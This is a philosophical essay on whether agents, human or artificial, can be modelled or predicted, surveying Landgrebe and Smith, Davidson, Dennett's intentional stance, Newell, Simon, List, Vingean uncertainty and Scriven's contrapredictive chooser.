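Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but most of their evidence supports only the first. The proof that no program can decide whether any given program will stop assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They say that a suitable method would have to be a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport answers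 that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

He also notices that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough for engineering. That would make step 3 true by definition, and step 4 would then need much more support than it gets. Simon has doubts about step 4 as well, because researchers disagree about how much chaos there is in a healthy brain.

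Rapaport also objects that the argument requires machines to be perfect. People are imperfect drivers and sometimes miss a pun, so he sees no reason a machine should have to do better. Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never asked for perfection. In their view, our mathematics cannot model even a parrot finding food in an unfamiliar situation, at any level of exactness. This answers the objection, but it also makes their claim stronger, so the lack of a proof is more serious.

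Simon points out that "emulate" can mean two things. Emulating a hurricane could mean reproducing a particular one accurately enough to predict when and where it will reach land, or just producing a realistic one, which existing models can do. Aaronson's prediction machine requires the first kind of emulation, because it has to match Alice in particular. A human-level AI requires only the second, because it doesn't have to be a copy of anyone. Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can model an individual brain accurately, it doesn't follow that nobody can build something with the same general abilities.

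### Organisms that make use of chance

The physiologist Denis Noble and his brother Raymond start from the immune system. When it encounters an unfamiliar virus, it greatly increases the rate of mutation in the small region of DNA that codes for antibodies. This produces many variants, and the body keeps those that fit the virus. The mutations are random, but the organism controls where they happen and which variants survive.

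Noble and Noble (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, suggest that choice works in a similar way:

1. An organism meets a challenge that no reflex can deal with.
2. Random processes, which in animals with developed brains are mostly in the nerves, throw up possible responses.
3. The organism compares these with the problem and settles on one that is good enough.

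Nobody can predict the organism's choice, because nobody can predict what chance will produce. Its behaviour still makes sense afterwards, because the response it chose fits the problem. Noble and Noble say that parts of this account are speculative.

Some who hold this view compare life to poker rather than chess. A buffalo tries to guess which way a lion will turn, while the lion tries to guess what the buffalo expects. Jack may go up the hill both for water and because he is in love with Jill, and nobody can measure how strongly he feels about her at a given moment.

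Noble and Noble therefore hold that an agent's behaviour can't be predicted but can be explained afterwards. They don't rule out building an artificial agent, but they think it would be hard. Adding a random-number generator to a program would not be enough, because engineers would have to reproduce the way organisms use chance at every level, from molecules to social life. The resulting machine might count as alive, and Noble and Noble want governments to regulate research that could lead to one. They also accept something like step 2 of the four-step argument, since they hold that an entirely predictable AI would be merely a tool. Denis Noble similarly writes in *Modern physiology vindicates Darwin's dream* that organisms that did not use chance in this way would be automata.

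However, this account involves ordinary chance, not Knightian uncertainty. A doctor can be confident that a vaccine will produce antibodies without knowing which mutations will occur. *The Dynamical Emergence of Biology From Physics* makes the general point that reliable functions emerge from very noisy molecules. A model that gave the right probabilities could therefore model a Noble-style agent well without predicting each choice.

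The use of chance is also not unique to living things, as *New lessons from biology for economics and business* acknowledges. Engineers sometimes design aerials by having a computer make random changes to a design, test the results and keep the best. Noble and Noble could reply that people chose the test. That is true, but the important difference would then be where the goal came from, which has little to do with chance.

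### The uses of a screwdriver

A second biological argument concerns novelty. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) uses the example of a screwdriver, which can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scratch a name on a wall. The number of uses is indefinite, and unlike whole numbers, they have no natural order. The paper concludes that no procedure could list them all and that no general procedure exists for finding a new one.

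The same is true of the parts of organisms. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm long before any dinosaur flew. Nobody can say in advance which new uses will turn up, so nobody can write equations for the evolution of life like those for the motion of planets.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, apply this to AI. They argue that algorithms cannot deal with uses that no one can list beforehand and, unlike organisms, cannot exploit new opportunities in their surroundings. They conclude that human-level AI is out of reach as long as AI research relies on algorithms.

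*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference between algorithms and organisms as one between small and large worlds. An algorithm works in a small world, where somebody has already defined the problem, while an organism lives in a large one and must first work out what is relevant. For example, water is like syrup to a single-celled paramecium, which has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body instead. What matters to each depends on its size and on what it is trying to do, and ultimately on its need to stay alive. Jaeger and colleagues think that nothing is relevant to an algorithm, because it has no such need.

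Proponents of this view accept that a computer can simulate aspects of agency, but they deny that agency is a computation or that any algorithm could capture it completely. Their position therefore allows for partial models.

The step from "no list" to "no algorithm" is doubtful. A program can print every possible string of English words in order of length, so it will eventually print every use of a screwdriver that anyone could describe in English, along with a lot of nonsense. The program lacks a general method for picking out the uses that would work, but so do people. Someone who needs to open a tin thinks of something that might work and tries it, and a program can do that too. The screwdriver argument gives a good reason to doubt that anyone can predict which new uses will appear, but it does not show that a machine could never find one.

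The claim that machines have no aims of their own is separate, since a machine could be extremely inventive and still have none. This claim is close to Bruiger's view that an organism acts on its own behalf.

### Davidson and strict laws

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a more abstract argument in his 1970 paper "Mental Events". It starts from three claims, all of which he accepts:

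1. Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them.
2. Where one event causes another, a strict law covers the two, meaning a law without exceptions.
3. There are no strict laws for predicting and explaining mental events.

These claims look inconsistent. If deciding to order soup makes someone's lips move, claim 2 requires a strict law, and claim 3 seems to rule one out. Davidson's solution is that a law applies to events only under a particular description. We can describe the same event as a decision to order soup or as a pattern of activity in nerve cells, and a strict law may cover it under the physical description even though none covers it as a decision. It follows that a mental event with physical causes or effects is itself a physical event. Davidson used the name "anomalous monism" for this view that there is only one kind of event, but no strict laws for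 events under their mental descriptions.

Davidson's main reason for claim 3 is that we attribute beliefs and wishes to people by trying to make sense of them as a whole. Suppose the friend who orders lentil soup every day announces that they hate lentils. They might be joking, have changed their mind, or be eating lentils on a doctor's advice. We choose the interpretation that makes the friend most reasonable in light of everything else they say and do, and we may revise it later. Physicists don't use this standard when they describe electrons. Davidson concluded that no strict law could connect wanting soup with a particular type of brain state, because we apply mental and physical descriptions by different standards.

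Davidson allows that someone might know the entire physical history of the world. He says only that this would not enable them to predict or explain a single mental event *described as mental*. They might still predict every sound the friend makes at lunch. His argument therefore excludes a strict science of beliefs and decisions, but not a complete model that has to predict only movements and sounds. It also allows ordinary explanations, such as that the friend ordered soup because they were hungry, and rough rules about what hungry people do.

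He also doesn't deny that scientists could build an artificial person. In a later paper, "The Material Mind", he imagines that they have built an artificial man who is physically just like a human being. He argues that their knowledge of physics would still not supply the missing laws.

One objection is that minds are not special, because geologists and biologists have few strict laws either. Davidson largely accepted the point about laws. He thought that most practical science relies on rules with exceptions, which scientists can make precise only by switching to the vocabulary of physics. But he believed that the standard of rationality makes minds different. Even if he is right, the lack of strict laws alone does not put minds beyond science.

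### Weather and evolution

Meteorologists and evolutionary biologists are used to working without exact models. Landgrebe and Smith rightly say that weather forecasts are never accurate over longer periods, but forecasters can give useful probabilities for the coming week, check them against what happens and explain why a storm formed. As Simon says, computer models of hurricanes are imperfect but arguably still the best tools we have for coping with these storms.

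Evolution is even harder to predict, and nobody looking at the first fish could have foreseen giraffes. Biologists can still explain how giraffes evolved, and they can sometimes predict a result. *The Dynamical Emergence of Biology From Physics* mentions haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Birds that live at high altitudes have repeatedly evolved haemoglobin that binds oxygen more tightly. The mutations often differ, so a biologist could expect the tighter binding without being able to name the mutations that would produce it.

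The lack of an exact model does not mean that there is no science, and Landgrebe and Smith don't say that it does. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, they hold that we can make predictive models of only small portions of reality, and that progress depends on flexible rules of thumb, which let people act without a full description. This describes medicine and weather forecasting quite well. But if doctors can work this way, it is hard to see why engineers who want to build an intelligent machine can't.

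### Building without a theory

Steps 1 and 2 of Landgrebe and Smith's argument assume that engineers must have a predictive model of intelligence before they can build it. Saba (2022), in a review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, disagrees, citing AI pioneer John McCarthy's remark that we can build systems we cannot understand. Saba's example is a program that rewrites itself as it runs. Such programs run on ordinary computers, even though no general method can predict what all of them will do.

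Landgrebe and Smith considered a version of this objection in 2021. They replied that if engineers build a working device by trial and error, somebody can always model it mathematically. This is easy for a neural network, because the network is itself an algorithm. They mention GPT-3, an early language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

This is correct, but nobody had that model of the finished machine before training began. To train a network, engineers choose a general structure, a large set of examples and a measure of error. A computer then adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time to reduce the error. The engineers don't need to work out how the finished network will solve a problem or have a model of how a human would solve it.

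Landgrebe and Smith also reject the idea that intelligence might evolve in a machine without a plan. They argue that we don't know how to engineer the drive to survive or imitate the pressure of natural selection, and that evolution is more complex than the intelligence it produced. But training does not have to imitate all of evolution. Simon adds that a network in training shows several of the seven properties, since its parameters keep changing and it can get stuck in one region of its possible states. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a computer can imitate some of the output of a complex system without being one. That may be so, but a machine that produced intelligent output would still refute their claim about what engineers can achieve.

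AI systems now do things that are hard to reconcile with that claim. In August, Collas (2026) wrote in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that language models had begun to refute long-standing conjectures and to solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars.

In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep their core argument and apply it to language models such as ChatGPT. In replies to their critics, they say that these models only calculate the most likely continuation of a text and can respond only to prompts related to their training material. They say that real intelligence can deal with new situations. If a machine seems creative, they credit the people who designed it.

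Long-open problems are a difficult case for these replies. Nobody had the solutions, so the training material cannot have contained them and the engineers could not have put them into the system. The engineers deserve credit for building something that could find the solutions, but according to the argument, they could not have built it without a model of mathematical thought.

Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably reply that mathematics has fixed rules, like Go, which they accept machines are very good at. Jaeger and colleagues could also reasonably add that mathematicians had already defined the problems, so the system was working in a small world and on somebody else's goal. Success in mathematics does not show that a machine could look after young children in a playground, Landgrebe and Smith's example of something no machine will do. Still, proving theorems is part of human intelligence,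 and engineers have built a system that does it without first having a theory of how people do it. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in San Francisco, the city Landgrebe and Smith chose for their argument about cars.

None of this makes minds any easier to model. A machine can prove a theorem without giving us equations for a mathematician's brain, and the people who trained the machine could not have written down its solution to an open problem in advance. Collas similarly argues that the theorems and proofs machines produce are only the residue of mathematical work, and that its real product is human understanding.

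*Cognition spaces* (2026) leaves open whether artificial systems that never go through anything like biological development can become as complex as natural ones. But it observes that unexpected kinds of complexity tend to appear wherever evolution or learning occurs, in machines as well as in nature.

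## The view that agents are predictable through their goals

People predict a friend's lunch order from what they know the friend likes. Some philosophers and AI researchers generalize from everyday predictions like this one. They hold that agency is what makes some complicated systems predictable at all, which reverses the four-step argument.

### Three stances

The best-known version of this view comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes three strategies for predicting a system, which he calls stances.

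Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a system will do by applying the laws of physics to what it is made of and what is acting on it. A chemist does this with a new material, and so does a cook who knows what happens to a pot left too long on the burner. Dennett assumes this would always work in principle, leaving aside some complications from quantum physics, but for most things the calculation would be too long to carry out.

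When we take the design stance, we ignore what a thing is made of and assume it will do what its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. If the clock is broken, or if someone has filled it with liquid helium, the prediction fails and we have to go back to physics.

The intentional stance is useful when even the design is too complicated or unknown. It has four steps:

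1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been able to observe.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants, in the light of what it believes.

The observer begins by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as evidence of particular weaknesses appears. The observer can attribute false beliefs to the agent, but they need a special explanation. For example, if a man was awake and watching while someone loaded a gun, few people will believe him when he says he didn't know it was loaded.

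A chess computer's moves can be predicted from all three stances. In principle, an opponent could trace the electricity through its circuits or follow its program line by line. Opponents instead expect the computer to make a good move. A position may allow thirty legal moves, but Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen will have any merit. The intentional stance therefore rules out most of the moves, even when it can't narrow them down to one.

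### Malcolm's man on the ladder

Many people feel that the intentional stance is a stopgap that a complete physical explanation would replace. Norman Malcolm defended this view in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). In his example, the wind blows a man's hat on to a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it back. Normally we would say that he climbed because he wanted his hat. Now suppose a theory of the nervous system could explain and predict every bodily movement not caused by outside forces, without mentioning purposes. Malcolm argued that if the man's earlier brain states were enough to produce his movements, he would have climbed the ladder in exactly the same way even if he hadn't wanted the hat. It would then be false that he climbed because he wanted it.

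This supports something close to step 2 of the four-step argument. Dennett's *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973) is partly a reply to it. Suppose someone asks whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. We would normally do the sum ourselves and say yes. If he adds that his wife, who is no mathematician, designed the machine, we have to study her blueprints. If he has just dropped it, we have to examine its parts. In both cases we stop assuming that the machine calculates correctly because that is now in doubt, but we have not found the assumption to be false. Even if the machine had to show 108, given its parts, 108 is still the right answer. In the same way, a proof that the man had to climb the ladder, given the state of his nerves, would not show that climbing was an unreasonable way to get a hat.

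Dennett also holds that arguments are causes, since they set air in motion, move eardrums and change what happens in the listener's brain. The man might have stayed on the ground, for example, if a neighbour had shouted that the hat on the roof wasn't his. Dennett uses this point to answer the common view that you can argue with a person's reasons but not with a chain of causes.

This weakens Malcolm's central step. The man would have climbed without wanting his hat only if he could have lacked that want while his brain stayed exactly the same. Malcolm considers the reply that the intention is a state of the brain, and rejects it because he thinks it makes no sense to look for an intention's location. But his opponents need only the weaker claim, which few scientists would deny, that a man who didn't want the hat would have had a somewhat different brain.

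Mechanical explanations do sometimes make us withdraw the word "intelligent". Dennett's example is the wasp *Sphex*, which paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow and checks inside before pulling it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. On one occasion this happened forty times. Behaviour that had looked thoughtful then seems simply mechanical, which Dennett thinks is because the explanation is so short. A full explanation of a human being might fill twenty volumes of fine print, and the wasp gives us no reason to expect that such an explanation would make the human look stupid. He accepts that any finite mechanism will handle some situation badly. If people are mechanisms, they are therefore imperfectly rational, as we already knew.

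### The Martian and the dinner guest

Dennett later considered the extreme case of a predictor who doesn't need the intentional stance at all. The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested imagining Martians so intelligent that people are to them what thermostats are to engineers. By tracking every particle, they can predict the Dow Jones index days ahead without thinking of anyone as wanting to buy or sell.

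Dennett argues that these Martians would still be missing something real. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But they don't see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways, or that somebody else could have placed it, with the same effect on the market.

To illustrate this, he imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen after they hear Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She asks whether the caller is really coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to buy wine on the way and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole journey, including the moment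 when the driver avoids a collision by braking at a junction five miles away. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how anyone could know that the person who got out to buy the wine would get back into the car.

Dennett points out a flaw in the story. The Martian is competing with the human, so he must already think of at least one human as somebody who makes predictions and wants to win. Dennett concludes that no creature that observes, predicts and communicates could do without the intentional stance entirely, because it would have to take that stance at least toward itself.

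A critic might say that the Martian lacks only a shortcut. He could repeat his calculation for thousands of slightly different starting positions, with other traffic and other wine shops, and notice that the car nearly always arrives with a bottle in it. That seems right, but to say in general when this happens, he would need a term for what the successful cases have in common, something like "the driver has promised to bring wine home", and so would have discovered intentions. Either way, the example counts against step 2, since the Gardners' dinner guest is completely predictable from physics and doesn't seem any less of an agent for it.

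### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

Dennett denies that agency depends on who is observing the system, though he says that his early explanations sometimes invited that reading. If a system is an agent because it is useful to treat it as one, a thermostat might seem to be an agent for somebody who knows nothing about machines but not for the engineer who built it. However, while observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, how well it would work is an objective fact. It would work well on people even if every observer preferred to use physics.

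In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which are abstract points that nobody could touch or see. The centre of the smallest sphere that would contain all the socks he has ever lost is also an abstract point, but scientists only have a use for centres of gravity. Dennett suggests that this usefulness is the kind of reason we should care about when calling something real.

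However, Dennett's view doesn't draw a sharp line around agents. He applies the intentional stance to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about deciding that spring has come, and even to lightning, which an electrician once told him wants to find the best way to the ground. He admits that some of these are metaphors or worse, but he thinks there is no point on the way from thermostat to person at which real belief suddenly begins. A thermostat has perhaps half a dozen states that could be called beliefs, and they are hardly about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank. If we give it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its inner states would suit fewer and fewer other jobs. Eventually it becomes natural to say that it has beliefs about the particular room it heats.

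List thinks that Dennett still ties agency too closely to interpretation. He proposes a small change, which is to treat the success of intentional explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence indicates that someone can drive, but the ability doesn't consist in having the licence. This makes agency independent of observers, but it also leaves List with the question of what agency consists in, which Dennett can avoid.

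### Newell's knowledge level

Computer engineers also predict one system in several ways, by describing it as electrical circuits, as operations on ones and zeros, or as a running program. In *The Knowledge Level*, the AI pioneer Allen Newell (1981) proposed that there is another level above the program. At this level, the system is an agent with goals, knowledge and a body it can act with, and its behaviour follows a single law, the principle of rationality. If the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

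Newell defines knowledge as whatever we can attribute to an agent that lets us calculate its behaviour from the principle of rationality. This definition explains why the method is so easy to use. Most of what an agent knows is about the world around it, which the observer can also look at. To predict a chess player's move, an observer can study the same board, pretend to have the player's goal and see which move seems best. The observer works out the move by thinking about the game, so they don't need a theory of how the player thinks.

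Newell acknowledges that these predictions have gaps. He retells the story of *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a king forces his daughter's lover to open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a beautiful woman he will have to marry behind the other. The princess finds out which is which and signals to him, and he opens the door she chooses. The story ends without revealing what was behind it. Even if we knew everything the princess knows, and both of her goals, we couldn't say whether she would rather see her lover dead or married to her rival. Newell says that the dilemma is hers and not the scientist's. She did make a choice, but a description of her knowledge and goals may not determine what it was.

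Newell calls the knowledge level "radically" incomplete, meaning that it may be unable to account for whole ranges of behaviour. It works well for predicting that people will find the way to their own bedrooms, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of figures, but poorly for predicting whether people will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) similarly argues that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a definition that works in every possible situation.

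So prediction from goals cannot provide the complete model that step 1 describes. But when Newell's agent is a computer, a complete description of its program determines what it will do from a given starting point and inputs. If Newell is right to call this system an agent, then some agents have complete models and step 4 is false. A defender of the argument would have to deny that the computer is an agent, however well its goals and knowledge account for its behaviour.

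### Simon's ant

Newell worked for many years with the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (not the reviewer of Landgrebe and Smith). In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant turns to climb a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path is irregular and hard to describe when drawn on paper. A friend who saw the drawing might guess that it showed a skier's path on a rocky slope.

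An ant's path across a beach is complicated because the beach's surface is complicated. The ant knows roughly where home is but can't see far, so it deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Simon suggests that an ant is quite simple if we consider only how it behaves, even though its cells are complex. A small robot with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle, might take much the same path.

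Simon then makes the same claim about human thinking, but he treats a person's memory as part of the environment rather than part of the person. This makes the claim less extreme than it sounds, because memory contains nearly everything that makes an accountant act differently from a violinist. He claims only that the machinery that uses the memories is simple.

Even in this modest form, the idea weakens the argument that agents are too complicated to model because their behaviour is complicated, since much of that complication may come from their environment. How much we need to know also depends on what we want to predict. We would need a map of every pebble to predict the ant's next turn, but we can predict that it will end up at the nest just by knowing that it is going home.

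Economists often make the second kind of prediction. By assuming that a business tries to maximise profit, they can often predict how it will change its prices after a new sales tax, without knowing who makes the decisions or how. Simon warns that this works only while the system is coping well. A bridge behaves like a flat road until someone overloads it, and then we learn about the materials it is made of. Similarly, an agent's behaviour on an easy task mainly reflects what the task requires, and its inner limits "show through" when the task becomes too hard.

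### A choice that friends can predict

List uses the same approach to explain free will. He proposes that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there is more than one thing it could do.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

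Someone who raises a hand to vote "yes" in a committee meets the third condition. The hand would have stayed down if the person had not intended to vote yes, and it would still have gone up if they had had the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of the person's brain cells is a worse candidate for what made the difference, because the hand would also have gone up if a few cells had been in a different state.

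List thinks an AI system could meet all three conditions, but he doesn't try to settle whether any existing system does. Researchers dispute whether language models meet the first. The models may answer the same question differently if the wording changes, which suggests they have no stable beliefs. But researchers have also found parts of these models that reliably track where places are and when events happened. List agrees with those who regard this as largely an empirical question.

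We assume the second condition whenever we explain what a system does by its goals. If we ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping, we are treating stopping as one of its options. The third condition is that the system's goals and its picture of the world sometimes explain its actions better than its low-level code does. On this account, neither a thermostat nor a simple chess computer has free will, because we can explain both perfectly well without mentioning choice.

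List argues that even a deterministic program, whose exact state fixes what it does next, can have alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a delivery robot wants to reach the station and knows of two open routes. Many detailed states of its circuits fit that description, and some lead it to take the first route while others lead it to take the second. Both routes are therefore possible at the level of goals and knowledge, even though the full details leave only one. A sceptic will say that this possibility is only our ignorance of the details. List replies that if our best explanations of agents work at the higher level, the possibilities at that level are the ones that matter for free will.

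This is also why List doesn't think free will requires unpredictability. He dislikes alcoholic drinks and orders something else whenever he goes to a restaurant. His friends know this and can predict what he will order, but he still has a choice each time, and it is up to him. They can predict his choice because he makes it for a reason they understand.

Aaronson could accept all of this and still insist that free will requires unpredictability, because List's friends can predict only what kind of drink he will order, while the prediction machine would predict everything Alice ever does. List would ask whether, even with such a machine, the best explanation of her actions is still that she chooses them.

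Aaronson's machine does pose a problem for List. He denies free will to the chess computer because a non-intentional explanation is available, and he says an AI system could have free will if such explanations were practically infeasible. The machine might make them feasible for Alice, and it would be odd if she lost her free will when it was switched on. List could reply that a list of correct predictions isn't an explanation. The machine may predict that Alice will turn down a job, but it doesn't explain why she will turn it down rather than accept it, just as the Martian couldn't explain why the driver got back into the car.

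A working machine would be enough to worry Aaronson. List would have reason to worry only if scientists also found a simpler explanation of Alice's behaviour than her reasons, and it worked at least as well, as they did for the wasp.

### Knowing who will win

Predicting a result can be much easier than predicting the actions that lead to it. Chess ratings provide a way to put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, which many chess organisations use, the expected score of player A against player B is

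E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

where R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the two ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over 100 games, A should score about 91 points, perhaps from 85 wins, 12 draws and 3 losses. With an advantage of 800 points, the figure rises to 0.99.

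The weaker player, B, can do this calculation before the game and be fairly sure of losing. But B cannot foresee each of A's moves in every position, because B could then play those moves too and would not be 400 points weaker. As the rating gap grows, the result becomes more certain, but A's moves probably become harder for B to guess.

The formula uses past results, not goals, so a statistician who had never heard of chess could apply it. Goals explain why the advantage carries over to positions that neither player has seen before. Knowing a player's goals also lets us recognise when to ignore the ratings. For example, 0.91 is the wrong number if A is a grandfather who wants his granddaughter to enjoy the game.

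A result can be predictable, and its details unpredictable, without an agent producing it. Nobody can follow each molecule in a hot cup of tea, but the tea will predictably cool. The chess case is different because A responds to whatever B does. If B finds a clever defence, A looks for another way to win, whereas the tea does not look for another way to cool.

### Vinge, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy

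The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the same problem when he tried to imagine machines far more intelligent than people. In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, he described writers who extrapolated as carefully as they could and met an "opaque wall" across the future. To work out exactly what a superhuman character would do, an author would have to be as clever as the character.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, offered a more hopeful version of the idea in his 2008 essay *Expected Creative Surprises*. He observed that an intelligent opponent's surprises differ from a random-number generator's because the opponent's actions are hard to predict but the outcome is not. Contributors to Arbital, a reference website, later named this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As a program becomes more intelligent, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about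 the outcome. The contributors stressed that this is different from knowing nothing about the program.

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than any human, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the system. But the system is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

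The argument has the same form as the one about the weaker chess player, and it is a good rule of thumb but not a strict proof. Turing's operator could work out every move of a chess program by following its rules on paper, even if the operator was bad at chess. Yampolskiy could correctly reply that the operator and the rules together play exactly as well as the program. But then a person with a copy of a superhuman program, a huge amount of paper and a few million years could predict its moves too. In practice people are too slow to do this, but the argument doesn't take speed into account.

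This view also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision would make the same one. A commenter on the forum post *more on predicting agents* gives a counterexample. Alice believes in teamwork and Bob in working alone. Each knows what the other believes, so they can predict each other perfectly, but each keeps to their own strategy because they think it is better, and one of them may be badly wrong. The post proposes measuring the relative intelligence of two agents by how well each can predict the other. Another commenter replied that, by this measure, nothing would be more intelligent than a true random-number generator.

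Yampolskiy agrees that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and he quotes several people who think we could predict a good deal about superhuman machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that we might predict what the world will eventually look like from the values of whoever builds the machines, since the machines would be powerful enough to make the world conform to those values. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that we can at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. The Arbital contributors imagined finding a giant alien machine. If it had superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried power efficiently, even if we didn't know what the power was for.

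These points are reasonable, but results are easier to predict in chess than in most of life, because the rules limit what a stronger player can do and both players know them. Outside chess, an agent may use facts the observer doesn't know, as a twentieth-century engineer could have done in the tenth century. We may also care about more than the result. Yampolskiy notes that there are endless ways to reach any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. A passenger who tells a ruthless driver to reach the airport by noon can be confident of arriving on time, but might also want to know whether the driver will run red lights.

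### Goals chosen afterwards

Choosing the goals after the event can easily make the intentional stance look successful. Dennett raises this objection himself, using the example of the lectern in the hall where he was speaking. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, and the lectern does. But everybody already knew that it wouldn't move, and Dennett had picked the belief and desire to fit.

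Malcolm describes a man who says that he wants his hat back. The man has a ladder, he isn't afraid of heights and nothing else is stopping him, yet he leaves the hat where it is. According to Malcolm, we would conclude that he didn't really want it. The rule that people do what they believe is necessary to get what they want is true because of what "want" means, so no experiment could refute it. When a prediction fails, we can always keep the rule and change our minds about the goal. If the friend orders an omelette instead of soup, we can say that the friend must have wanted a change.

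To predict anything, therefore, we have to settle on the goal first and risk being wrong. The human in the Martian contest did this. If two people had not got out of the car, the prediction would have been wrong, even if the human had later given a different account of what Mrs Gardner's caller wanted.

A goal that fits everything an agent has done so far can still fail in a new situation. An employee who has always agreed with the boss may want to give good advice or may just want to be liked. Nobody can tell which from those occasions alone if the boss has always been right. The two goals lead to different predictions on the first day that the boss is wrong, which may be the day when the prediction matters most. (How far we can infer goals from behaviour is a separate problem.)

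### Predicting mistakes

The intentional stance also has trouble with mistakes, because it predicts that agents will do what is sensible. In his 1973 essay, Dennett says that lapses are in principle beyond its scope. A chess player may correctly predict that an opponent will forget about a knight as soon as the queen moves. This prediction depends on having noticed that the opponent, or people in general, tend to forget such things, even though it sounds like a prediction from the intentional stance. A full account of the tendency would have to describe how the opponent's memory works, so it would belong to the design stance or the physical stance.

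In other cases it isn't even clear which beliefs to attribute. Dennett tells of a man in a bar who phoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits were birds. When the biologist said no, the man swore and hung up. Did he really believe that rabbits were birds? When people contradict or deceive themselves, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Someone who insists that there must always be such a fact will see this as a weakness in the theory.

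Even with fairly sensible people, the stance works better for broad descriptions than for details. Dennett concedes that we can't use it to predict exactly which shares a trader will buy or the wording of a politician's speech, though we may still be able to predict that the politician will side with the unions against the party. He also imagines the American secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this has ever happened, yet we can predict that the president would dismiss him, that reporters would write about it and that readers would send letters to the editor. No practical extension of physics could come close to predicting those letters.

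Predicting an agent from its goals can also be combined with knowledge of its weaknesses. According to Dennett, a programmer in the early days of computer chess could beat a program by exploiting flaws he knew he had built into it. Once programs could improve themselves, their designers no longer knew where the flaws were, so they had to assume, like any other opponent, that the machine would find a good move.

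## Whether any agent is unpredictable in principle

People often know what others expect of them, and sometimes they deliberately do something else. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued about whether this makes some agents impossible to predict, even for a predictor with perfect information in a deterministic world. By contrast, a programmer who has found a flaw in a chess program can keep exploiting it because the program has no information about what he expects.

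### Scriven's contrary chooser

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, starts from predictions that become false because the person they are about learns of them. For example, an insurer turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, takes more care and doesn't have one. Psychologists have long known about this problem, and their usual remedy is to keep the prediction secret. Scriven argues that secrecy isn't always enough, because a person who doesn't want to be predicted may be able to work the prediction out.

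He calls such a person "contrapredictive", meaning that proving the predictor wrong is worth more to them than the difference in value between their best and worst options. Suppose the friend who usually orders lentil soup values the soup at 5 and an omelette at 3. The friend is contrapredictive if defying a prediction is worth more than 2.

The proof also requires that the friend knows all the information the predictor is using and can work out what follows from it before ordering. Suppose the information implies that the friend will order soup. The friend derives this too, realises that the predictor has derived it, and orders the omelette, so the information implied something false. The same happens if it implies that the friend will order the omelette. Scriven concludes that the information either contains a mistake or doesn't imply any prediction. He says that a prediction kept secret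 still counts as a prediction, but that nobody can make a true one in this case.

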